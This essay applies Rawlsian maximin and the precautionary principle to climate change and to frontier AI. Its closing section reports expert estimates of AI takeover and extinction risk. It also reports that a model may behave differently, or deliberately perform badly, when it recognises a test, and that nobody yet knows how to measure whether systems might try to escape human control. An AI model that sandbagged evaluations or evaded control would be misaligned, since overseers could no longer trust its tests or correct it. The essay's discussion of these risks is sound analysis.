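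The reply shows that the principle can apply to expensive precautions, but only if the people who bear the cost can easily spare it. In Gardiner's example, everyone is sure of a decent life and gives up only luxuries. Poor people can't easily spare the money when precautions make food or energy more expensive. Sunstein says that anyone who wants to use maximin when the costs are serious has to drop the gains condition, and then needs some other reason to ignore probabilities.

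Sunstein objects to the total cost of precaution when there are many hazards. Suppose a society faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards and has no probabilities for them. It also faces an equal number of hazards that would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities between 1% and 90%. It can eliminate any of them, but doing so is expensive. Maximin appears to require spending on every potentially catastrophic hazard, yet dealing with even one might leave no money for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of occurring.

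A defender of Gardiner's principle could answer that the gains condition applies to the precautions as a whole. If each precaution costs 2% of a country's income, people may hardly miss the money for one, but thirty would take 60%. The whole programme then fails the gains condition, even though each precaution passes on its own. Applied this way, the principle would not bankrupt the country, but it gives no guidance on which precautions to keep.

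Maximin cannot help a society choose which hazards to eliminate. If two hazards could each cause human extinction, eliminating one leaves the worst possible outcome unchanged. Maximin applied to all hazards together therefore provides no reason to eliminate any of them unless the society can eliminate every one that is equally bad. Applying it to each hazard separately requires ruinous spending.

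### When both options could end in the same disaster

The same difficulty arises with a single hazard if precaution only makes the disaster less likely, as in Buchak's emissions model. In the restrict-or-proceed example, Restrict would no longer remove the threat if other countries might develop the technology anyway.

| Option | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 40 | 5 |
| Proceed | 100 | 5 |

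Maximin now ranks the options equally. Sunstein thinks that when two options have roughly equivalent downsides, a chooser without probabilities should take the one with an immeasurably better upside. This is maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, and here it favours Proceed. But suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance under Restrict and a 90% chance under Proceed. Restrict then has an expected utility of 36.5, against 14.5 for Proceed. Even without exact figures, knowing that Restrict makes the catastrophe much less likely would be a strong reason to choose it.

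Someone who cares about precaution could therefore add a rule to choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe. The rule is sensible, but it does not follow from maximin and has a consistency problem.

### Peterson's impossibility result

Defenders of precaution generally agree that some benefits are worth a slightly higher risk of catastrophe. In Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson proves two theorems about how precaution conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. The stronger theorem concerns a chooser who can compare likelihoods without giving them numbers and who regards outcomes beyond some level of badness as "fatal". Boyer-Kassem illustrates this with a pesticide that might improve crops but might also kill 1,000 people a year in the Netherlands. Peterson shows that no set of preferences can satisfy all four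 of these conditions:

1. **Precaution:** If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the act that is less likely to do so, provided that the difference in likelihood is large enough and the outcomes are not negligibly unlikely.
2. **Trade-offs:** If a worse nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
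3. **Dominance:** If one act turns out at least as well as another in every state, do not prefer the other act.
4. **Total order:** Preferences rank every pair of acts, never run in both directions and are transitive, so anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

Boyer-Kassem explains the trade-offs condition with a gamble that has equal chances of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Suppose the chance of gaining 10 falls from 25% to 15%, and the chance of gaining 5 rises from 25% to 35%. This makes the gamble worse, but shifting 10 percentage points from losing 10 to losing 5 makes up for it. The average gain is zero before and after the two changes.

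Stefánsson proved a stronger version of the theorem with fewer and weaker assumptions. His argument doesn't need numbers, but they make it easier to follow. Suppose three policies carry a 1%, 1.5% and 2% chance of a fatal outcome, and a difference of one percentage point is enough for the precaution condition to apply. The 1.5% policy brings enough extra prosperity to be at least as good as the 1% policy, and the 2% policy is at least as good as the 1.5% policy for the same reason. By transitivity, the 2% policy is at least as good as the 1% policy. But it is a full percentage point more likely to be fatal, so the precaution condition requires the chooser to prefer the 1% policy.

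Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects his assumptions. He argues that the theorem covers only choices in which people know all the possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when some outcomes are unknown. For example, scientists did not foresee that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. Stefánsson agrees that this limits the theorem but answers that nobody has yet formulated a plausible, precise decision rule for such cases.

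His objection to the trade-offs condition is more fundamental. He thinks precaution is based on the idea that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can compensate for the risk, so a supporter of precaution would never have accepted the condition. He also thinks it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against the loss of lives elsewhere. Stefánsson replies that most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs because they do not want to be absolutists. His example is research on artificial intelligence. Most people support it despite knowing that many scholars have warned of catastrophic risks, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses.

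The philosopher Daniel Steel, whom Stefánsson quotes, objected more narrowly that someone who can only sort outcomes into categories such as "good" and "catastrophic" cannot tell when one change in likelihood exactly offsets another. Stefánsson's version of the theorem avoids this problem by requiring only that a benefit at least make up for some increase in risk. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) weakens the assumption further, requiring only that, for one pair of acts, the act that is sufficiently more likely to be fatal is still an acceptable choice. The theorem then holds even if people cannot compare all outcomes in value or likelihood.

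Boyer-Kassem also gives a counterexample to Peterson's precaution condition. A nuclear power plant is leaking, and a repair team can follow plan X or plan Y. With illustrative probabilities added, the case looks like this:

| State of the leak | Probability | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless to either plan | 35% | Repaired | Repaired |
| Dangerous to plan Y | 15% | Repaired | The team dies |
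| Five faults dangerous to plan X | 10% each | The team dies | Repaired |

Plan X could fail through any of five faults, each with a 10% chance of killing the team, for a total risk of 50%. Plan Y has a 15% chance of killing the team. Peterson's condition compares only the most likely fatal state for each plan, which is 10% for X and 15% for Y, so it favours the more dangerous plan if that difference is large enough. Stefánsson replies that the five faults should count as one state because they have the same consequences. He accepts that the condition could go wrong if the faults led to different fatal outcomes, and would apply it only where there is clearly just one fatal outcome. That is enough for the theorem, since a sound general principle should also give coherent results in simple cases.

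*Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2017) and *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) continued the dispute, but neither author changed his view. Stefánsson and Stewart have since answered the more technical objections. The remaining choice is between accepting trade-offs and letting a fixed difference in catastrophic risk override every benefit. Stefánsson finds rejecting all trade-offs too implausible, though he allows that some supporters of precaution may be willing to do so.

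Gardiner's principle does not seem to be vulnerable to the theorem. Peterson's precaution condition compares acts that could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and maximin ranks such acts equally if those outcomes are the worst possible. Gardiner's principle also applies only when people care little about the gains, so it does not require them to refuse a great benefit to reduce a risk slightly. But it avoids the contradiction only because it gives no guidance in many of the cases where a society most needs it.

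Stewart suggests using expected utility first, and precautionary reasoning only to choose among the options that remain. The chooser keeps every option that has the highest expected utility on at least one permissible set of probabilities, then applies a further rule to those options. In the original restrict-or-proceed example, if the probability of catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, only Proceed remains, so no cautious rule is needed. If the range is 50% to 80%, both options remain, and the chooser can then use maximin to select Restrict.

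### Small risks that add up

A precautionary principle could set a threshold and ignore catastrophic risks below it, instead of comparing the difference in risk between two options. Stefánsson shows that such a rule can be transitive and still permit each chemical in a set while forbidding the whole set, even if the chemicals do not interact. A regulator therefore couldn't safely assess chemicals one at a time. It would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever want to use.

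Decisions made over time have the same problem, which Thoma discusses in *Time for Caution* (2022). Suppose a principle calls for precaution when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%, and each new deployment of a technology carries an independent 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one of *n* deployments causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of deployments | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
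|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% (just below the threshold) |
| 11 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |

No single deployment comes near the threshold, but the first eleven together exceed it. To keep the total risk below the threshold, the principle has to apply to the whole series. Even then, people may be tempted to postpone precaution. Once ten deployments have passed safely, their risks are in the past, and the next ten again carry a combined risk of just under 1%. A regulator who looks only at the next ten will never see a risk that reaches the threshold. Most real thresholds are also vague, so one more deployment never seems to make the difference.

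The realism requirement makes Gardiner's principle vulnerable to the same problem. A catastrophe from any one deployment may be too unlikely to count as a realistic threat, even though a catastrophe from a long series of deployments is entirely realistic. Expected utility has no such threshold, so even a small risk counts in every deployment decision. In the original restrict-or-proceed example, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe lowers the expected utility of Proceed by 0.095.

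In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to artificial intelligence. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system may add very little to the probability of human extinction and bring considerable benefits, so a precautionary principle would probably favour going ahead. The same principle would probably recommend caution if it were applied to all such decisions together. Vredenburgh sees nothing in the principle that determines whether to apply it to each decision separately or to all of them together. She expects culture and politicians' time horizons to settle this, and she doubts that politicians will choose an approach that leads to a ban on powerful systems, because their thinking about climate change has been short-term.

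The severity of a catastrophe, like its probability, can build up over time. Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive AI risks, which come from a sudden large event, and accumulative ones, in which many systems gradually weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risks to a financial crisis. Banks can reduce their cash reserves for years and still borrow from one another when they run short, until reserves are so low that a shock brings down the whole system. For such risks, she recommends monitoring how resilient the whole system is, much as central banks stress-test commercial banks.

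The table simplifies the problem by assuming that the risks are equal and independent. Developers might learn from early deployments and make later ones safer, or each new system might be more powerful and more dangerous than the last. In either case, a regulator has to track the total risk, which requires at least rough probabilities, but Gardiner's principle was meant for situations that lack them.

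### Sunstein's comparison of magnitudes

Sunstein's own proposal keeps the idea that maximin makes sense when people lose little by following it, but replaces Rawls's strict gains condition with a comparison. He says regulators should consider how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. He thinks they can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities.

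| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −5 |
| Second | 15 | −6 |

Maximin favors the first option because its worst outcome is −5 rather than −6. Sunstein thinks that is reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. If people hardly care about that difference and 15 is much better than 10, he sees no need to follow maximin. His regulatory example is a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires a ban, but if the loss matters little, regulators might reasonably allow the technology.

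The comparison works because it shows how likely the worst case must be to justify avoiding it. If the only possible results of allowing the technology are the two Sunstein gives, a ban has the higher expected value only when the chance of the loss is above 99.5%. Regulators can doubt that the chance is that high without knowing it exactly. If the figures in his table are utilities and both options turn out badly in the same circumstances, the first option is better only when the chance of a bad result is above about 83%. But if the fall from −5 to −6 really matters 500 times as much as a one-point difference elsewhere in the table, that threshold drops to about 1%.

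This makes the test useful for costly precautions, which Gardiner's gains condition may exclude, and gives regulators some basis for choosing among hazards. As indirect support, Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which people chose how to distribute goods. Most rejected both Rawls's difference principle and plain average utility, preferring to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

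The test requires regulators to judge how much better or worse one outcome is than another, which may be hard when they are comparing deaths in a pandemic with the huge expense of controlling it. It also gives no clear answer when the possible loss and gain are both enormous. Sunstein accepts that such cases call for judgement instead of a simple rule. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That is hard to reconcile with his own warning that guarding against every potential catastrophe could leave a society in poverty.

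## Does climate change meet Rawls's conditions?

Gardiner presented climate change as a central application of his precautionary principle. In 2010 he argued more modestly that there is a reasonable case for applying Rawls's conditions to it, and he thought the gains condition was the most contentious. The choice is between fast mitigation, which cuts greenhouse gas emissions to net zero within a few decades, and slower mitigation, which costs less now but leads to more warming later.

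### How likely is catastrophic warming?

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C, a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, so the probability that sensitivity lies outside that range is at most 10%. These are still the IPCC's latest ranges, because the panel opened the first draft of its next physical-science assessment to expert reviewers only in August (IPCC, 2026). The range may move up, because a report in January concluded that the climate is probably more sensitive than scientists had expected, according to Carbon Pulse's *Earth's GHG sensitivity likely higher than thought* (2026).

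Warming also depends on how much people emit. Aris (2026), in *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time*, reports that the highest of the new emissions scenarios leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, down from 4.6°C in the previous set. The older scenarios assumed growth in coal use and high renewable energy prices that did not materialise. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* adds that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, because scientists remain unsure how the climate will respond. The scenarios don't come with probabilities, but this matters less for humanity as a whole, because emissions are largely a human choice. In a decision table, they therefore belong with the options, not with the states that nobody controls. A single country, however, still has to guess what the others will emit.

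Probabilities are much less secure for tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change in the climate system keeps itself going. One possible example is a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps Europe mild. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June workshop of 61 experts. The participants broadly agreed that global warming will weaken the circulation, but disagreed about whether it has done so since about 1850. They also thought that scientists cannot yet reliably detect an approaching collapse from statistical warning signs, such as a slower recovery from disturbances.

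Some researchers do estimate probabilities. The Croatian news site tportal describes one study, based on 21 computer simulations, in *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*. The study put the chance that a collapse is already unavoidable at 10%, even if emissions had peaked in 2025. With a more realistic rate of melting in Greenland the chance was 23%, and it rose to as much as 80% if the world took until 2100 to reach climate neutrality. Jonathan Baker of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, called the study valuable but warned that its model has limitations and that researchers need to compare several models.

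Other models range from no slowdown of the circulation by 2100 to a slowdown of 65%, according to Antena 3's *Descoperire îngrijorătoare*, a Romanian report on a different study. That study narrowed the range to between 42% and 58% by checking the models against ocean observations. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf commented that people had once considered even a 5% chance of collapse too high, and that the new estimates suggest a chance above 50%.

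Whether a range from 5% to 55% is too wide to be useful depends on what people give up by being cautious. In the restrict-or-proceed example, Proceed has the higher expected utility anywhere in that range if the benign outcome is worth 100. If the benign outcome is worth only 42, Restrict has the higher expected utility above about 5.4%, which is almost the whole range. A society may therefore not need maximin to justify fast mitigation if it is cheap, and if it is very expensive, the gains condition fails and maximin does not apply.

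Gardiner points out that most of the IPCC's probabilities come from expert judgement rather than directly from causal mechanisms, so someone who distrusts subjective probabilities could still regard climate change as a case of uncertainty. He also thinks that accepting the panel's probabilities would not help opponents of action, because many are high enough, and the damage serious enough, to justify significant measures anyway.

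### Shue's known mechanism

The philosopher Henry Shue developed a version of the argument that does without probabilities above a minimum. As Shue (2015) explains in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, a society ought to act promptly and vigorously when three conditions hold together:

1. **Massive loss:** The possible losses are massive.
2. **Threshold likelihood:** Scientists understand the mechanism that would produce the losses, and the conditions for it to operate are accumulating.
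3. **Non-excessive cost:** Prevention does not cost too much.

Shue thinks that once a threat passes the likelihood threshold, people should ignore its exact probability and make it as unlikely as they can, until further reductions become too expensive or they find good evidence that the threat is improbable. He stresses that a threat of unknown probability is not necessarily unlikely.

The second condition is a better test of realism than a mechanism alone. We can observe carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere, but nobody can observe a similar build-up of the conditions for a nuclear war over a rude remark at a state dinner. Shue doesn't specify how far the conditions have to accumulate, so the test still requires judgement.

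Scientists may understand how an ice sheet melts without knowing every combination of air temperature, water temperature and currents that could start an irreversible collapse. Shue argues that people can still prevent the collapse if they can block something that every such combination requires. He compares this to avoiding a punch from a man who hits people only when they call him fat. Someone who doesn't mention the man's weight doesn't need to assess his mood. For the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the thawing of Siberian permafrost and the disruption of the AMOC, the common requirement appears to be the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide. This partly answers Sunstein's worry about a society that faces many hazards and can't afford to remove them all, since cutting emissions reduces several at once.

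Shue supports the mechanism with evidence from the distant past, including a disruption of the Atlantic circulation during a cold period called the Younger Dryas. But MacGilchrist and colleagues report that the evidence for a total collapse at that time is weaker than scientists once thought, although the circulation almost certainly changed in strength and structure.

The argument is more urgent because the last chance to prevent a disaster may come decades or centuries before the disaster. Drawing on 2014 research, Shue believes that humanity missed its chance to save the West Antarctic Ice Sheet before most people had noticed the danger. If people cut emissions and it turns out they had a later chance, they will have done more for their descendants than they had to, but if they wait and miss the last chance, nobody can repair the mistake. This comparison is persuasive only if the cuts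 are affordable.

### How much would people lose by cutting emissions?

Kim (2019) collects older estimates of the cost of limiting warming in the notes to *An extension of Rawls's theory of justice for climate change*. In 2014 the IPCC estimated that measures likely to keep warming below 2°C would reduce consumption in 2100 by about 4.8%, relative to a baseline in which consumption grows several times over during the century. The economist Nicholas Stern had put the annual cost of a somewhat looser target at about 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2050, give or take three percentage points. Kim notes that even opponents of drastic cuts, such as the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, have agreed that the world could afford them.

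The IPCC gave a similar estimate in its most recent assessment of mitigation, from 2022. It estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would make world GDP 1.3% to 2.7% lower in 2050 than under existing policies, not counting the climate damage avoided. The world economy would still at least double between 2020 and 2050. An economy that doubles in 30 years grows by about 2.3% a year, so people would on average reach a given income roughly seven to fourteen months later. That is close to Gardiner's imagined case, in which people wait two years longer for luxury goods.

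On the IPCC's figures, mitigation would cost trillions of dollars a year in 2050. Even that seems bearable if it means the world becomes twice as rich about a year later. So the dollar cost doesn't seem to support the objection Gardiner attributes to Sunstein, that climate change can't meet the gains condition because mitigation costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The loss is bearable for people who already have enough, but a world average doesn't show how it falls on different people. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that it could be grave for billions of poor people. They reject the assumption that the world has the means to decarbonise and lacks only the will. Making materials such as steel, cement, plastics and ammonia produces 31% of greenhouse gas emissions, more than generating electricity does. Ammonia,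 which is made mostly from natural gas, is the basis of the artificial fertiliser that much of the world depends on for food. Getting the transition wrong could therefore damage food supplies and energy security as well as economic growth.

Steigleder and colleagues also doubt that poor countries can industrialise on wind and solar power, because both are intermittent and take up a lot of land. They cite power densities of 500 to 10,000 watts per square metre for fossil fuels, 5 to 20 for solar and 1 or 2 for wind. At those densities, a megacity that uses an average of 10 gigawatts would need 500 to 2,000 square kilometres of solar panels, compared with 1 to 20 square kilometres for fossil fuels. A responsible government of a poor country can't be sure that rich countries will cut their emissions, so its safest way to prepare for a hotter climate may be to get richer. The cheapest way to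 do that may be to burn coal, but the result would be catastrophic if every poor country did so.

Shue replies in *Mitigation gambles* (2018) that clean energy is rapidly becoming competitive on price in developing countries such as India, so fighting poverty does not depend on cheap fossil fuels. Modellers lowered their highest emissions scenario partly because renewable energy had become cheaper than they expected, which gives him some support. But cheap solar panels do not replace coal in a steelworks or natural gas in a fertiliser plant. Steigleder and colleagues accept that the world should decarbonise, and they are more convincing about how fast it can do so than about whether it should.

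Their point about poor countries does not show that mitigation must harm the poor. Rich countries could cut their own emissions faster and pay for clean energy elsewhere. Steigleder and colleagues are sceptical, because development aid has a poor record and nothing suggests rich countries will become good at it on such a scale. If they are right, the gains condition may hold for an ideal climate policy but fail for the one governments would actually carry out.

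### Which outcomes could people hardly accept?

Much of the harm from high warming would be unacceptable in Rawls's sense even if humanity survived it. According to Common Dreams' *'Time for Half Measures Is Over'* (2026), if the Atlantic circulation shut down, London could have winter temperatures below −20°C, and shorter growing seasons could threaten the food security of hundreds of millions of people. Kim argues that climate change could also destabilise vulnerable liberal societies and so undermine international peace. That matters to a Rawlsian because people who lose just institutions lose the liberties that Rawls's principles were meant to protect.

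The case that climate change could cause human extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation is much weaker. The IPCC gives no probability for either. Shue thinks that societies are more likely to collapse first from political struggles over how to respond to a threatened physical disaster. This is plausible but hard to test. Some of the physical changes would also be slow. The East Antarctic Ice Sheet holds enough water to raise the sea by about 50 metres, but Steigleder and colleagues point out that if it took several hundred years to melt, people might have time to adapt, especially if they became much richer in the meantime. A rise of several metres within this century would leave much less time to adapt.

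Maximin favours fast mitigation only if the worst outcome of fast mitigation is better than the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Eugen Pissarskoi, whose argument Steigleder and colleagues discuss, denies that it is. He considers a policy that holds greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a level often associated with the 2°C target. According to one climate model, this could still lead to 11°C of warming. Pissarskoi concludes that only a return to the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million would be safe from climate catastrophe. That would mean removing vast amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, partly by growing trees and energy crops on land that people need for food. The resulting conflicts could end in nuclear war.

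| Policy | If things go well | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hold greenhouse gases at 560 parts per million | About 1°C of warming | Extreme warming |
| Return to 280 parts per million | Sustainable societies with less material wealth | Famine and possibly nuclear war |

Since both policies could end in catastrophe, Pissarskoi needs some other way to choose. He prefers the return to 280 ppm because people can still influence a social crisis as it develops, whereas nobody can stop certain natural processes once they have started. Steigleder and colleagues reply that it might be easier to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight than to stop a widespread social conflict.

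Pissarskoi's worst case is also doubtful. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million is one doubling, so the eventual warming equals the climate sensitivity. His figure of 11°C is more than twice the top of the IPCC's "very likely" range for that sensitivity. Steigleder and colleagues call the model an outlier and criticise Pissarskoi for giving people no way to judge its result less likely than others. His argument shows how much maximin depends on which possibilities count as realistic.

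A less exotic example raises the same difficulty. In the study that tportal describes, the Atlantic circulation may already be bound to collapse, even on the most optimistic path. Collapse can then happen under both fast and slow mitigation, so if it is the worst outcome, maximin ranks the two equally, as it did the emissions policies in Buchak's model. Yet a 10% chance that the circulation is bound to collapse is much better than an 80% chance, and that difference is the best reason for fast mitigation in this case.

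### Some people pay and others are protected

Rawls's chooser gives up possible gains to protect themselves, but with climate change, people alive today bear most of the cost and later generations get most of the protection. Shue accepts that this turns a question about prudence into one about morality. He thinks the conclusion is just as firm, because people today would otherwise keep relatively minor savings by exposing others to relatively major losses without giving them a say. He has compared this kind of gamble to a bet in which someone aims a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping person's head, pulls the trigger, and wins £750 if the gun does not go off.

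The change affects what it means to "care little" for the gains. People alive today may care a great deal about cheap energy, but the people at risk would not be the ones enjoying it. The following invented example uses the same scale of well-being as before and lists the two groups separately.

| Policy | Rich people now | Poor people now | Future people, mild climate | Future people, catastrophe |
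|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mitigation | 95 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Slow mitigation | 100 | 40 | 80 | 5 |

Both rich and poor people today do better under slow mitigation whatever happens to the climate, so maximin gives neither group a selfish reason to choose fast mitigation. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, however, the worst position is 20 under fast mitigation and 5 under slow mitigation, so maximin selects fast mitigation. But the gains condition fails, because someone who turns out to be poor cares a lot about the difference between 20 and 40. If the cuts left poor people at 4 instead of 20, maximin would favour slow mitigation. If rich people paid the whole cost and ended up at 85 while poor people stayed at 40, the gains condition would look much more plausible, since only people who are already well off would lose anything.

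The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon gives two Rawlsian arguments for strong precautions against runaway climate change. One applies maximin to the choice between precaution and inaction. The other uses Rawls's idea of the "strains of commitment". People in the original position must agree in good faith, so they cannot accept a principle if they might find it unbearable to honour once they know their place in the world. People who might live through a climate catastrophe could not sincerely agree to a principle that allows earlier generations to risk it for their own prosperity.

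McKinnon considers the "unbearable strains" argument the stronger of the two. It suits the change of chooser better than maximin does, because it depends on whether each person could accept the principle from their own position, including those who would pay for mitigation and those who would suffer from climate change. It also does not require the gains from inaction to be trivial. However, it protects poor people alive today as well as future people. A family that must go without electricity for the sake of the climate may find that unbearable too. *Max Power*, an article on energy justice, describes this as a tragic choice, in which tight emissions limits could deny many people alive today the energy that justice entitles them to. The strains argument therefore supports fast mitigation only if someone other than the poor pays for it.

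Part of the danger may no longer be avoidable, so future people might find some strains unbearable under any principle. The argument is strongest for risks that earlier generations could still have reduced through sacrifices they could bear.

Another complaint is that it is unfair for people of working age today to face a larger bill because their predecessors delayed. Shue, who counts himself among those predecessors, agrees but denies that this reduces what people today owe to later generations. If someone cheats a person out of $5, that person can't make up the loss by repaying only half of a $10 debt to somebody else. They can demand compensation from the cheat, and Shue similarly suggests a special tax on older people to help pay for mitigation. People owe no more than they can reasonably bear, and he thinks rapid emissions cuts are well within that limit.

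Some of the people who pay for mitigation would also be protected by it. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* disputes the common assumption that mitigation is a net cost for people alive today, because many of them would benefit from avoiding dangerous warming later this century. In the simulations of the Atlantic circulation, the earliest collapse came around 2060, when many of today's children will be in middle age. On average, though, 84 years passed between the point of no return and the full collapse, so most of the people at risk would still be in later generations.

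### A verdict on each condition

**Probabilities.** Climate change mostly fails this condition. The uncertainty about global warming as a whole is bounded, and the range for climate sensitivity is narrow enough to guide policy. Tipping points such as the collapse of the Atlantic circulation more plausibly meet the condition, because probability estimates differ so much that a sceptic could fairly call them "extremely insecure". Even so, scientists have good reason to think faster emissions cuts make such a disaster less likely.

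Rawls's condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum holds for well-off people, who would lose roughly a year of economic growth by 2050. It fails for poor people if cutting emissions makes their energy more expensive and slows their development. Anyone making a precautionary argument from Rawls's conditions therefore has to specify who pays. The argument is much stronger for rapid cuts in rich countries than for a uniform limit on every country's emissions.

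**Unacceptable outcomes.** Slow mitigation clearly meets this condition, whether or not warming could cause human extinction. Fast mitigation could also have outcomes that people can hardly accept, but governments can avoid many of them by protecting food supplies and energy for the poor. They cannot rule out that the climate has already passed a tipping point, so fast mitigation does not provide the secure minimum that Rawls's argument for maximin requires.

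## Does frontier AI meet Rawls's conditions?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop. The catastrophe people fear most is that a misaligned future system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers never intended, takes control from humanity or kills everyone. The same technology might cure diseases and make the world much richer, so people could lose far more by restricting it than well-off people would lose by cutting emissions.

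How much they would lose depends on the restriction. Companies can keep releasing each system when they think it is ready. Governments could instead require companies to get approval before a release. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a statement in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls arguing in June that governments should have the power to block releases. Developers could also slow down, as Amodei urged the whole industry to do in September, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

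A pause would stop work on more capable systems for a fixed time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines the United States and China suspending large training runs while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. The strictest option is to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay.

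### How likely is a catastrophe?

Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Estimates of extinction by 2100 were lower in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median was 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups closer.

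Some people who know the recent systems well give higher figures. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports another estimate from inside the industry. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who worry about such risks still think the extreme ones are a few years away, not a few months.

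Others distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe altogether. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that seemingly precise figures often hide weak assumptions about how a catastrophe would happen. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe.

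These figures do not all measure the same thing. A takeover might leave most people alive, so its probability can be higher than that of extinction. Christiano's coin-flip estimate also assumes that developers take few precautions, so it belongs only in the row for continuing as fast as possible. He thinks that under realistic policies the risk would be lower, though still exceptionally high.

The evidence about existing systems is better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's misalignment assessment for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section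 in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A risk estimate that depends on models' limited abilities becomes outdated as those abilities grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important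 evidence.

Better tests might narrow the range, but the systems may interfere with testing. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model may behave differently, or deliberately perform badly, when it recognises a test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even over months.

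### Does disagreement count as uncertainty?

The estimates range from under 1% to about 50%, but this spread may not be a case of bounded uncertainty. If it were, it would be enough to justify choosing Proceed in the original restrict-or-proceed example.

Forecasters who disagree with each other may all be wrong, so the range of their estimates does not bound the probability of catastrophe. For existing systems, the evidence supports an upper bound, though METR's doubts make it insecure. For superintelligence, nobody has a comparable basis for setting an upper bound. Rawls's probability condition therefore fits superintelligence better than it fits global warming, where physical measurements limit the plausible range.

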